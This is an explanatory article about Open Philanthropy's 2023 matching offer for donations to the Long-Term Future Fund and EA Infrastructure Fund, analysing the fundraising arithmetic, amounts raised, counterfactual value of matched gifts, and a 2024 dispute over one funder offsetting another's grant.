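# Open Philanthropy's 2023 match of donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund

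## The match: why it was offered, its terms and what it raised

On 2 August 2023, Open Philanthropy promised to add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave to two grantmaking funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), over the next six months. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was then the dominant funder of AI safety and effective altruism work. The match replaced the fixed grants Open Philanthropy had been giving both funds. The stated aim was to make them less dependent on Open Philanthropy, although the match could itself give them up to $7M of Open Philanthropy's money.

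Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. EA Funds serves donors in that movement who would rather not choose recipients themselves. They give to one of its four funds, and that fund's managers, mostly part-timers with day jobs in the field, decide which applicants get the money. According to EA Funds' announcement of the match, the project began in 2017 and separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2020, though both remained part of the same host charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. In 2022 EA Funds paid out about $35M, including some $12M through the LTFF and $13M through the EAIF. These figures come from a fundraising appeal, Linch (2023), by the LTFF manager Linchuan Zhang, whose forum name is Linch, and Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds.

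The LTFF made small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, especially from AI. Zhang and Parikh's examples include $200,000 for computing and stipends at a new AI research group in Cambridge, and $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk. The fund's managers have since decided to close it (EA Funds, *Closing the LTFF*). The EAIF funds work that supports the effective altruism movement itself, such as local groups and conferences. One grant of $8,300 was for a short introductory book and brochure in Czech.

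### A shortage of money and a very close donor

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February and planned to give away between $100M and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned together. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported their open letter, in which they lamented that FTX looked unlikely to honour many grants they had committed.

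The funders that remained had more applicants and less money. Applications to the LTFF rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). At the end of 2022 the managers raised the fund's bar, the score an application needs to be funded. Under the new bar they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. They were still spending about $1M a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July they had $992,870 left, roughly one month's worth. So they put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that had cleared the new bar. Public donations had been falling for a year, partly, in Parikh's view, because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly.

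Open Philanthropy was already a major funder of both funds. In 2022 it supplied 40% of the LTFF's money and 84% of the EAIF's, according to Linch; Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF share at about 45%. It also covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds, which Parikh, in a reply under the EA Funds announcement, estimated at about $700,000 a year for all four funds.

EA Funds also shared staff with Open Philanthropy, which funded it. Its two most important fund chairs both worked there under Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking to build up the community of people concerned with the long-term future. Asya Bergal had chaired the LTFF since February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy that April. Max Daniel had chaired the EAIF since mid-2021 and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Zabel also sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation's UK arm, and in that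 role she met Parikh regularly and advised him on EA Funds' strategy and day-to-day questions.

Parikh qualified this by saying that most of the LTFF's money had come from other donors, that Open Philanthropy's grants carried few restrictions, and that the organisation as a whole saw little of the funds' work, though Bergal and Daniel may have seen more. But he also described several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in grant decisions than either he or the Open Philanthropy employee who assessed EA Funds thought necessary. Fund managers can defer to a donor in this way without being told to, so having few restrictions on the grants would not prevent it.

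Parikh wrote that after the FTX Future Fund shut, he and Open Philanthropy both became more interested in having a grantmaker that outsiders could recognise as independent. Open Philanthropy's staff approached him earlier in 2023 with proposals for separating the two organisations. Zhang and Parikh later said that Open Philanthropy also wanted to limit the reputational risks of being so entangled.

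### The terms

For six months from the day of the announcement, Open Philanthropy would give each fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5M per fund. A fund that raised $1.75M from other donors would receive the full match, for a total of $5.25M. Open Philanthropy attached conditions to check that the funds were still working broadly as they had before, and EA Funds expected to meet them. The managers could still do things outside those conditions, but without the match.

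Open Philanthropy would not match any funder that gave more than $5M a year to the two funds combined, or that seemed to give more than $20M a year to effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority) and the reduction of existential risk. The match was meant to make the funds less reliant on a dominant donor, and Zabel said that matching such large gifts "would run the risk of making Funds more dependent on current major donors".

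Parikh wrote that Open Philanthropy might renew the match, but plausibly at a lower rate, since by then the funds would have had more time to find other supporters.

The same announcement included the staff changes. Daniel stepped down as chair of the EAIF that day, and Bergal planned to leave the LTFF chair in October. Parikh thought it unlikely that anyone would again chair a fund while employed at Open Philanthropy, but he did not firmly commit to this, and the plan did not bar Open Philanthropy employees from serving as ordinary fund managers. He would also switch his regular meetings to a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. He expected the plan to require time for fundraising, force the funds to reject promising applications, and make a difficult search for new chairs necessary.

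In her section of the announcement, Zabel described the match as a way to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought well of them, and she warned readers not to take it as a strong endorsement. She also said that without the match, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the same money on other grants in its longtermist portfolio.

That disclosure bears on the counterfactual effect of a gift, which is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives the LTFF $1,000, Open Philanthropy adds $2,000, and the fund never reaches its cap. The LTFF gains $3,000, but $2,000 of that comes out of Open Philanthropy's other grants, so the good the donor has done depends on how the two uses of that $2,000 compare.

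Under the old fixed grants, donors had a different worry, which Linch explained: an extra $1 from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to cut its own grant by $1 and spend the money on its other projects. A gift that another funder can offset in this way is called fungible. In the extreme case, a donor who gives the LTFF $1,000 has in effect given it to whatever Open Philanthropy funds next, and the LTFF has no more than it would have had anyway. Under the match, Open Philanthropy's contribution rose with the public's gifts, up to the cap.

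### How much the funds needed

Parikh set the LTFF's target at $1M a month, an amount he was confident its managers could distribute to projects above their current bar. Based on recent months, he expected donors to give about $120,000 a month. The match would add $240,000, for a total of $360,000, leaving the fund $640,000 short each month, or $3.84M over the six months. Since each extra dollar donated would bring two more from the match, he calculated that the fund needed about $213,000 a month in additional donations, or $1.27M over the whole period.

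Dividing by three is correct only while the match lasts, and here it would have run out. The expected $720,000 plus another $1.27M comes to $1.99M in gifts. Matching all of that would have taken $3.98M, but the match was capped at $3.5M, so the LTFF would have ended up with $5.49M rather than the $6M it wanted. To reach $6M, donors would have had to give about $1.78M more than expected, because Open Philanthropy would have matched only the first $1.03M of that extra amount.

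Linch and calebp (2023) (calebp is Parikh) included the cap in their calculation for the fundraising appeal of 29 August, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. They also added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs, raising the target to $6.2M, and rounded the expected gifts down to $700,000. Matching would turn those gifts into $2.1M and leave a shortfall of $4.1M, so they asked for a further $2M. Open Philanthropy would add $2.1M to match the first $1.05M, but would not match the remaining $950,000. Of the increase from $1.27M to $2M, about $0.5M corrects for the cap, and nearly all the rest is operating costs.

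| Six-month budget | LTFF, 2 August | LTFF, 29 August | EAIF, 2 August | EAIF, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.0M | $6.2M | $4.8M | $5.0M |
| Gifts expected anyway | $0.72M | $0.7M | $0.40M | $0.4M |
| Those gifts with the match | $2.16M | $2.1M | $1.2M | $1.2M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M | $3.6M | $3.8M |
| Extra gifts needed | $1.27M | $2.0M | $1.2M | $1.3M |

The EAIF's first estimate did not have this error, since its donors needed to give only about $1.6M in total, less than the $1.75M that Open Philanthropy would match. Its target of $800,000 a month is less reliable for another reason. Although the target was meant as a budget for becoming independent of Open Philanthropy, Zhang and Parikh based it on the share of the fund's past spending that they believed would meet Open Philanthropy's own bar for community-building grants. They had fairly brief input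 from Open Philanthropy and did not check the result with it.

### What donors gave

Donations came in quickly at first. By 13 September, counting only cash in the bank and very credible promises, the LTFF had raised about $1.1M and the EAIF about $0.5M before matching. In six weeks, both had raised more than Parikh had expected in six months. Zhang acknowledged that regular donors had likely given earlier than usual in response to the appeal, which probably explains some of the surplus. With the match, the funds had about $3.3M and $1.5M, enough to spend roughly $550,000 and $250,000 a month over six months. This was well below their targets, but Zhang no longer considered either fund very short of money for that period.

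After that the LTFF raised more than the EAIF. By 21 December it had reached its cap, so its donors had given at least $1.75M that qualified for matching. The EAIF had drawn only $1.3M of its $3.5M, according to an update under the EA Funds announcement. At two for one, that implies about $650,000 in gifts, only about $150,000 more than in mid-September. The same update included a forecast that the EAIF would not fill its match by the deadline, and a suggestion that donors with no preference between the two funds should now favour the EAIF.

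Further pleas followed. The EA Infrastructure Fund reported on 2 January 2024 that donors had unlocked about $1.5M of the match. Ten days later Barnes (2024), in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, wrote that about $2M was still available until 2 February and would probably go unused without more help. Most of it did. In their report on the EAIF's grants, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *March 2024*, gave the final figure: individual donors had contributed about $1.2M since 31 August, and Open Philanthropy had matched about $1M of that, for a total of $3.2M. It had therefore paid around $2M of a possible $3.5M. (The count begins four weeks after the match did, so it may leave out some early gifts.)

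The extra money had a visible effect on the LTFF. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023 and had returned to about its early 2023 level by the following spring, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Even so, the fund paid out $5.36M over those eleven months, or about $490,000 a month, half its target rate.

From mid-June 2023 to the end of March 2024, the EAIF paid out $1.39M, or roughly $146,000 a month, less than a fifth of the $800,000 a month it had budgeted. It finished with $2.3M in reserve. This was partly because its managers were being cautious, since they could not know in the autumn how much money would arrive, and they were also rethinking what the fund was for. Even so, the low spending and the money left over suggest that the fund probably overstated its need.

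### The match beside Open Philanthropy's recorded grants

Open Philanthropy's side of the match came to about $5.5M across the two funds. Its earlier support appears in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) lists $7,783,000 over two years, dated February 2022 and split between the LTFF and the EAIF. Another $3,150,000 followed in February 2023, of which Good Ventures assigned $150,000 to operating expenses, and a further $3,370,000 followed in May (Good Ventures, *Effective Altruism Funds*, 2023).

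In the six months of the match, the two funds received nearly as much from Open Philanthropy as they had from its two awards of early 2023, which totaled $6.52M. The match was therefore not a drastic cut, though the comparison is rough because the records don't show how long the earlier money had to last.

In December 2023 Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants totalling $5,026,513, for operating expenses and for regranting through the two funds, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023). These grants may have paid for the match, though neither that record nor Open Philanthropy's own nearly identical entry mentions it or breaks the total down by fund. By 21 December the LTFF had earned $3.5M from the match and the EAIF $1.3M, a total of $4.8M. That would leave about $227,000 of the award, a plausible sum for operating costs. But the match's final cost was about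 $5.5M, so if the award did pay for it, Open Philanthropy must have found the last few hundred thousand dollars elsewhere.

In a later comment on the *Long-Term Future Fund* page of Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Zhang reported that the LTFF had paid out its matching funds, though he did not connect them with a particular grant. Open Philanthropy also continued to pay for the office. In January 2025, a year after the match ended, it recommended another $602,000 for operating expenses, mainly salaries, according to Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025).

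## What a matched gift changed

The funds presented the match as a solution to offsetting, because a gift would now bring in money from Open Philanthropy instead of possibly displacing it. Linch and calebp added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy also wanted to let donors give "in non-fungible ways".

According to Zabel in the EA Funds announcement, the matching money would probably have gone to other longtermist grants, so what a matched gift achieved depends on how good those grants would have been.

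### The value of a matched dollar

Suppose that $1 in the hands of the LTFF does 1 unit of good, and that Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar, the one it would spend on its next-best grant, does *v* units. A fully offset gift is worth *v*, because it ends up paying for that next-best grant. A matched gift brings the LTFF $3 and costs Open Philanthropy's other grants $2. So

value of a matched gift = 3 − 2*v*

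Linchuan Zhang worked out two cases in a comment under the appeal. If a donor thinks Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar is 90% as good as the LTFF's, a matched dollar is worth 1.2 unmatched dollars. If the donor thinks it is only 10% as good, a matched dollar is worth 2.8. The match triples the value of a gift only for a donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's marginal grants are worthless. If Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar is as good as the LTFF's, the gift is worth the same as it would be without a match. If it is 1.5 times as good, the gift is worth nothing, and above that the gift does harm, because each dollar given pulls two more away from better uses.

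Compared with full offsetting, the match therefore changes the value of a gift by 3(1 − *v*), which is a gain for donors who prefer the LTFF's judgement and a loss for those who prefer Open Philanthropy's. It is odd for a fundraising offer to make some donors' gifts less valuable, but this fits Zabel's aim of amplifying other people's judgement. The old offsetting was probably only partial, which makes the gain smaller. At *v* = 0.9, an unmatched gift was worth between 0.9 and 1, so the match added 0.2 to 0.3.

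Zhang's calculation leaves out the cap. Let *p* be the chance that other donors would have drawn the whole $3.5M anyway. If they would have, an extra gift uses up matching money that a later donor would have drawn, and the fund gains only the donor's own $1. With this further term, which is not Zhang's, the value becomes

1 + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)

| Open Philanthropy's dollar (*v*) | Gift fully offset | Matched, *p* = 0 | Matched, *p* = 0.5 | Matched, *p* = 1 |
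|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The LTFF reached its cap by 21 December, six weeks before the deadline. Someone who gave it $1,000 in the autumn therefore drew $2,000 in matching funds that a later donor would otherwise have drawn, as long as at least $1,000 arrived in those six weeks. It almost certainly did, since the fund had expected about $120,000 a month even without an appeal. So with hindsight *p* was close to 1 for a small gift to the LTFF, and the match added almost nothing to it. Without a gift as large as $500,000, though, the fund might have missed the cap. Donors in September could have guessed that the fund would reach the cap, though they couldn't be sure, because it was then about $650,000 short with December still to come, and Zhang had thought that an ordinary end-of-year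 appeal would bring in $1M to $2M.

The EAIF was still far from its cap that day, so *p* was close to 0 and a gift was worth nearly the full 3 − 2*v*, with *v* measured against an EAIF dollar. Zhang advised donors to favour the EAIF, provided they also thought either fund a better use of money than Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar (*v* < 1). This condition matters because a low *p* makes the gift worse for a donor at *v* = 1.5. Barnes, appealing for the EAIF in January, told readers only that the fund would receive $3 for every $1.

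The match was more genuine for the EAIF than for the LTFF, but the EAIF had less use for the money, and an extra dollar there may not have been worth much. The fund had money in reserve after the match, and in November 2024 it announced in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* that it had no pressing need for more. If an extra dollar mostly sat unspent, *v* was higher than donors thought.

### What the next dollar would buy

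In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a post by the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang and Caleb Parikh tried to show donors what a little more money would do. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average clears a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh wrote the post.

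Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, added up their costs from the top, and divided the list into tiers by the total budget needed to reach them. He and Zhang drew grants at random from each tier, and Zhang altered and blended these into fictional examples. With $1M for six months, roughly what the fund had in reserves and firm promises, it might pay:

- $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety;
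- $50,000 for a technology policy consultant to advise a US think tank on a new existential risk division;
- $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of using language models to interpret AI systems.

With $5M, its target, it might add:

- $2,500 for two weeks' work on a paper about antitrust law and coordination on AI safety;
- $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish;
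- $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work for nine months with a senior researcher on safety evaluations.

The bar of 2.9 fell between these two tiers. By 13 September, after the first rush of gifts, Zhang estimated that the fund could afford everything in the $1M tier and about half of the $5M tier. A donor in mid-September was therefore already funding weaker grants than a donor in August.

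Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university, with some signs of interest and above-average ability, who wants a stipend for a project that does not much excite the managers. The median such application would have fallen slightly below the bar of 2.5 and just above the old bar of 2.0.

The scores can't be used to estimate *v*. Managers score carefully only near the bar, and they judge whether an application should clear it, not how much good it does per dollar. A rise from 2.5 to 2.9 shows that grants became harder to get, but not how much better the funded ones were. The examples also include little information about the applicants, who matter a great deal in the real decisions. One reader pointed out that the examples were drawn at random without regard to grant size, which mostly ranged from $2,000 to $169,000, so they may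 not show where a typical dollar goes.

The post did give donors a rule of thumb, which was to give elsewhere if another organisation's marginal funding was better than the LTFF's by a factor "between 1x and 3x, depending on how you view marginal OP money". The bounds are the values of 3 − 2*v* at *v* = 1 and *v* = 0. The rule leaves out donors who think Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar is better than the LTFF's.

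### Whether money was worth more in August

Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, thought the next $1.3M (about $430,000 before matching) would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. He was unsure about the value of funding beyond roughly $2M. Many of the applicants had just finished MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wanted to continue their projects, so he thought August was a much better time to give than December.

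When a reader asked how much better it was to give early, Parikh guessed that $100 now was about as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, after the match had ended. He called these figures mostly a gut impression. Much of the $350 figure comes from the match. With matching, a $100 gift in August gave a fund $300, and $140 in late November would give it $420 if the match still had room. By late February, $350 would give it only $350. Taken literally, the figures imply that a fund needed more money to make up for a three-month wait than for a six-month one, which makes sense only if money would be more plentiful in early winter than afterwards. Parikh did expect gifts to rise in December, though he probably did not mean the numbers this precisely.

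TylerMaule, a forum user, found the premium implausible because a 40% gain in three months is 160% a year even without compounding, and at that rate somebody should be borrowing money or bringing donations forward. TylerMaule doubted that many grantees would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months, and suggested paying half of each stipend immediately and the rest once the large donors contributed.

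Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, replied that the extra value came from funding more people, not from paying the same people more. He said the first step toward getting anyone to act differently would be for the funds to alert donors, which they were doing. Another manager argued that three-month grants would leave researchers spending much of their time looking for jobs and make it hard for project leads to hire. TylerMaule accepted that paying up front was better for the grantee, but would still rather fund 14 researchers on awkward terms than 10 on comfortable ones.

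That seems right if the later money is certain, but it wasn't. TylerMaule suggested borrowing $300,000 against the $3M to $6M that the funds seemed to expect by the end of the year, and offered to give to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds would pass 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang welcomed the offer but explained that if the current appeal brought in nothing, the funds should expect less in December too. They turned out not to need the loan. Gifts came in quickly over the next two weeks, and any premium there had been on 30 August must have shrunk a good deal.

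### Whether Open Philanthropy was on its way out

Parikh's exchange rates measured what was useful to the funds. MichaelStJules, another forum user, asked whether donors shouldn't also consider what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the matching money, such as fund something else or hold it for better opportunities. Parikh did not have a good sense of this, but he took Open Philanthropy's earlier large grants to the funds and its offer to match gifts as some evidence that it thought its alternatives were worse. Zhang replied that what mattered was how much worse, and gave the 90% and 10% examples.

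MichaelStJules then questioned whether there was a difference in the funds' favour. Open Philanthropy wanted to give the funds less in future, and it had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, had set out the new bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023), and by MichaelStJules's account, about half of Open Philanthropy's earlier longtermist grants would miss it. So the match might be an exit grant, like the last large grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its work on criminal justice reform. Or Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, now that the two fund chairs would have more time for their jobs there. Neither Parikh nor Zhang answered this comment in the thread.

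GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, explained in *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) that an exit grant lets a funder withdraw gradually so that the recipient has time to adjust. Some of Zabel's section reads like a case for an exit grant. She wanted to give the funds time to find other supporters, and to save Open Philanthropy's money for the projects it thought best. But she also wrote that the funds had often supported projects that looked valuable and that Open Philanthropy had not come across, and that backing other grantmakers guarded against its own blind spots. An ordinary exit grant would also be a fixed sum, whereas this one could have come to almost nothing if donors had given little.

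The match could well have been both a way for Open Philanthropy to withdraw and a test of whether other people wanted the funds to exist. Either way, Parikh's evidence is weak. Past grants show what Open Philanthropy thought of the funds before it raised its bar, and Open Philanthropy might accept a somewhat worse use of its money for the sake of the funds' independence. The higher bar isn't conclusive evidence for the opposite view either, because the LTFF had raised its own bar too.

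### If the freed money is never spent

MichaelStJules asked whether Open Philanthropy would otherwise have held on to the money, and the effect of a matched gift can depend heavily on the answer. Zabel's wording suggests that each $2 spent on the match was $2 less for other grants. That is true if Open Philanthropy gives away a fixed budget. But if it funds every project above a certain standard of quality, those projects would be funded anyway, and without the match the $2 would stay in the endowment until better projects turned up. Karnofsky discussed both ways of setting a funding bar.

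*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* models the endowment case. The model assumes that a large funder will fill a good charity's funding gap this year, so a small donor's $1 to that charity leaves the funder with $1 more for later. It also assumes that the funder spends an equal share of its capital each year, always on equally good projects, and that money has no use after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If the funder would take 20 years to spend everything and AGI arrives in 10, the funder will spend only half of the saved dollar, so the gift is worth half as much as it seemed.

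The model, applied to Open Philanthropy's global health spending, reduces a fully offset gift to 55% of its apparent value if AGI is 25% likely by 2029 and 50% likely by 2039. Shorter timelines (25% by 2027, 50% by 2030) reduce it to about 35%. The post's author expects the real effect to be smaller. A reader objected that the world might change slowly after AGI, which would leave the funder time to spend. Allowing for this raised the result by about 5 percentage points.

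Slow spending by Open Philanthropy makes a matched gift worth more, because the match pulls money out of the endowment. Suppose a donor thinks a dollar does as much good whether the funds or Open Philanthropy spend it, and Open Philanthropy would otherwise spend only 55% of the money in time. A fully offset gift of one dollar is then worth 0.55. A matched one brings the fund three dollars, two of them from Open Philanthropy, and is worth 3 − 2 × 0.55 = 1.9. At 35%, the figures are 0.35 and 2.3. These percentages come from global health, and a funder worried about AI has more reason to spend quickly as AGI approaches, so they only illustrate how much the answer can vary. There is also some evidence that the money would not have gone unspent for decades. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its main funder, Good Ventures, was by then approaching the rate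 of spending needed to give everything away within its founders' lifetimes.

### Older arguments about matching

Twelve years before the match, Karnofsky had advised donors to ignore such offers. In GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, he argued that most matches are illusory because the large donor would have given the same charity the same money anyway. GiveWell knew donors planning six-figure gifts who would almost certainly have let it present those gifts as matches, but it chose not to because doing so would have felt dishonest. He allowed that a match can be real when a funder needs others to help complete a fixed sum, or when it holds money back to influence where other people give, which he called influence matching.

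The 2023 match is closest to influence matching. Karnofsky accepted that an influence match moves extra money in the short run. But he thought that donors who respond to one let the funder choose for them and encourage funders to make unconditional gifts conditional. Open Philanthropy made its gifts conditional in 2023, although its stated purpose was to follow other donors' judgement. Vipul Naik, a reader of Karnofsky's post, replied that the funder pays for its influence, much as a supplier does by offering a charity a discount. Another reader suggested counting each matched dollar as the difference between the chosen charity's cost-effectiveness and the sector's average, which is almost the same as the 1 − *v* in the formula above.

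*The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* proposes a stricter test: take a match seriously only if the funder would match gifts to any charity. The 2023 match fails this test because it covered only two funds. Ignoring the match is a small mistake for a donor at *v* = 0.9, but for one at *v* = 0.1 it means leaving out 1.8 of a possible 2.8. Donors also have to trust the funder's account of what it would otherwise do. GiveWell itself later ran matches, and *GiveWell Donation Matching* criticizes GiveWell for essentially taking the matching donors' word that their money was extra. Zabel at least published where Open Philanthropy's money would probably have gone.

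GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes a problem small donors face without a match. If Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, each does better to give elsewhere after learning that the other will fill it, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. When one of them is a foundation that tops up whatever the public leaves unfunded, the public's choice of charity hardly matters. GiveWell therefore had Good Ventures announce its grants before the December giving season.

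A year later, GiveWell compared topping up with two alternatives, matching and splitting. Matching gives small donors a stronger reason to contribute, but it ties the foundation's spending to their decisions and may leave a charity with far too little or too much. (The EAIF match, for example, paid out $1.5M less than Open Philanthropy was willing to give.) GiveWell chose splitting, in which Good Ventures would fully fund the most valuable funding gaps and pay half of the other good ones, regardless of how much the public gave. It dropped this approach in 2016.

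Splitting can still offset small gifts if an unfilled gap carries over to the next year, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out. Suppose a charity needs $100 and a foundation pays half of the remaining gap each year. If nobody else gives, the foundation pays $50, then $25, then $12.50. If a small donor gives $10 in the first year, after the foundation has paid its $50, the foundation pays $20 in the second year and $10 in the third. By then the donor's $10 has saved the foundation $7.50, and if the gap keeps carrying over, the foundation will eventually save nearly the full $10. A matched gift can be slowly offset in the same way if the funder later looks at the reserves it helped to build and gives less.

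## When one funder cuts its grant because another has given

Large funders can offset each other's grants as well as small donors' gifts. In 2024 there was a public dispute over a case in which Open Philanthropy had apparently offset funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF runs grant rounds for organisations concerned with long-term survival, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

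In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024), who leads Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organization would like more funders to get involved in AI and was working to help them. A user named Linda quoted this in a comment on the forum copy of the review and told a story that suggested the opposite.

### The charge and the correction

Linda's first version of the story came from someone Linda trusted. In it, Open Philanthropy had approved a grant to an AI safety project that could still have used more money. Before Open Philanthropy paid, SFF promised the project a grant too. Open Philanthropy then cut its own grant by exactly that amount, "rendering the SFF grant meaningless". Linda did not name the source or the project, for fear of hurting their chances of future funding.

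Linda later posted an account from someone involved and apologised for misunderstanding the order of events. The project had applied to Open Philanthropy and was in active discussions with it in late 2022 or early 2023. During those discussions, the project received $200,000 in speculation grants, which people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can approve without waiting for a full grant round. Open Philanthropy confirmed only after that that it would fund the project, and offered the lower of the project's two budget levels minus the $200,000. Open Philanthropy had broken no promise, and Linda withdrew that charge but still thought this was a poor way to encourage other funders.

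The corrected account is still second-hand, because Linda was passing on what an anonymous participant had said. An Open Philanthropy employee checked internally and could not tell which project Linda meant, though another commenter had also heard of the case. The account is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy sometimes deducted other funders' grants in full, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

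### Who paid for what

The grantee found it roughly understandable that Open Philanthropy did not want to pay as much as it would have without SFF's money. But the grantee objected to Open Philanthropy cutting its grant by the full amount SFF gave, without even talking to SFF. Open Philanthropy could now spend $200,000 on other things it liked, while SFF's money had achieved nothing extra for SFF's own priorities.

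This complaint is stronger because Open Philanthropy had chosen the lower budget and SFF had acted early. The project presumably had plans for the higher budget, and SFF's grant could have paid for some of them. It also seems perverse for a funder to lose influence because it spared a project a long wait.

But the grantee also regretted not having pushed harder to make clear that part of SFF's money was not tied to the programme Open Philanthropy was funding. If Open Philanthropy thought that all $200,000 would go to that programme, the deduction looks more natural. It had judged the programme worth the lower budget, and in that case paying that budget in full on top of SFF's grant would have meant putting $200,000 into an expansion it had decided not to fund.

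Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, defended the practice from his own experience. Another grantmaker had already given him part of what he needed, and Open Philanthropy paid only the rest, which he thought "extremely reasonable". When Linda asked for details, he said he had needed salary for a fixed period of research after a grant from FTX fell through, and would not have worked longer for more money. Linda agreed that this was fair. His case is easier than the disputed one, though, because he had no larger budget that extra money could have funded.

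Nanda's other argument was that too much money can do harm. He knew of several AI safety projects that had tried to grow too fast. A project might be good with $100,000 and worse with $200,000. If Open Philanthropy gives it $100,000 and SFF then does the same, Open Philanthropy's grant has become harmful by its own standards. He also thought that a funder might reasonably offer to pay for everything but reduce its share to half if another funder joined, since waiting for everyone else to decide would be inefficient. This supports sharing the cost rather than deducting every dollar that someone else gives. Nanda ended up thinking that partial offsetting was probably better.

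The employee agreed that it was generally wrong "to fully funge against incoming funds from other grantmakers" once Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund something. By that rule, what Linda first described would be wrong, but the rule doesn't apply to the corrected story, in which Open Philanthropy had not yet agreed to anything when SFF's money arrived. The rule protects grantees who have made plans around a promise, but not SFF, whose $200,000 adds nothing to the project in either version.

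### Meeting halfway

Oliver Habryka had recommended grants for SFF as well as managing money at the LTFF. He thought that full offsetting created "really annoying fundraising dynamics" and that funders should mostly leave promised money alone, but still take each other into account. When he and a funder with the same annual budget wanted an organisation to have different amounts, each would pay half of its preferred amount, leaving the organisation halfway between the two. If the other funder had already brought the organisation up to the higher amount that funder preferred, he thought it fair to take back half of the difference.

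Suppose Open Philanthropy wants a project to have $500,000 in total, SFF wants it to have $700,000, and SFF has already given $200,000.

| Open Philanthropy's rule | It pays | Project has | Extra money from SFF's grant | Grantee's loss from disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full offsetting | $300,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Halfway | $400,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| No offsetting | $500,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

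Strictly, $400,000 is more than Open Philanthropy's share under Habryka's rule. Open Philanthropy would pay half of $500,000, or $250,000, and SFF would pay half of $700,000, or $350,000, so SFF should add another $150,000. The project gets $600,000 either way. One advantage of this split is that neither funder can raise the total at the other's expense. If SFF asked for $800,000 instead, the project would get $50,000 more, and SFF would pay all of it.

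"No offsetting" looks harmless in the table only because SFF gave just $200,000, expecting Open Philanthropy to give the rest. If both funders gave their full preferred amounts regardless, the project would have $1.2M, far more than either thinks it should.

Habryka's rule also assumes equal budgets, which these two funders did not have. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates that in 2025 Open Philanthropy (by then Coefficient Giving) gave $400M to AI safety and SFF gave $35M. Weighting the two preferred amounts by those budgets, which Habryka does not propose, would give the project about $516,000, close to the result of full offsetting. An even split is therefore generous to the smaller funder, though that may be worthwhile if the larger one really wants other funders involved.

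A grantee that doesn't disclose SFF's money until Open Philanthropy has paid ends up with $700,000 under any of these rules, provided Open Philanthropy does not claw anything back. Disclosing it earlier would therefore cost the grantee $200,000 under full offsetting, $100,000 under the halfway rule and nothing if Open Philanthropy ignores other grants. Nanda also saw the danger that grantees would hide other funding. Hiding a grant is risky because SFF publishes its recommendations, and one commenter assumed that Open Philanthropy's application form asks about other funding. But a grantee can get the same result without lying by applying to SFF only after Open Philanthropy has agreed to fund it.

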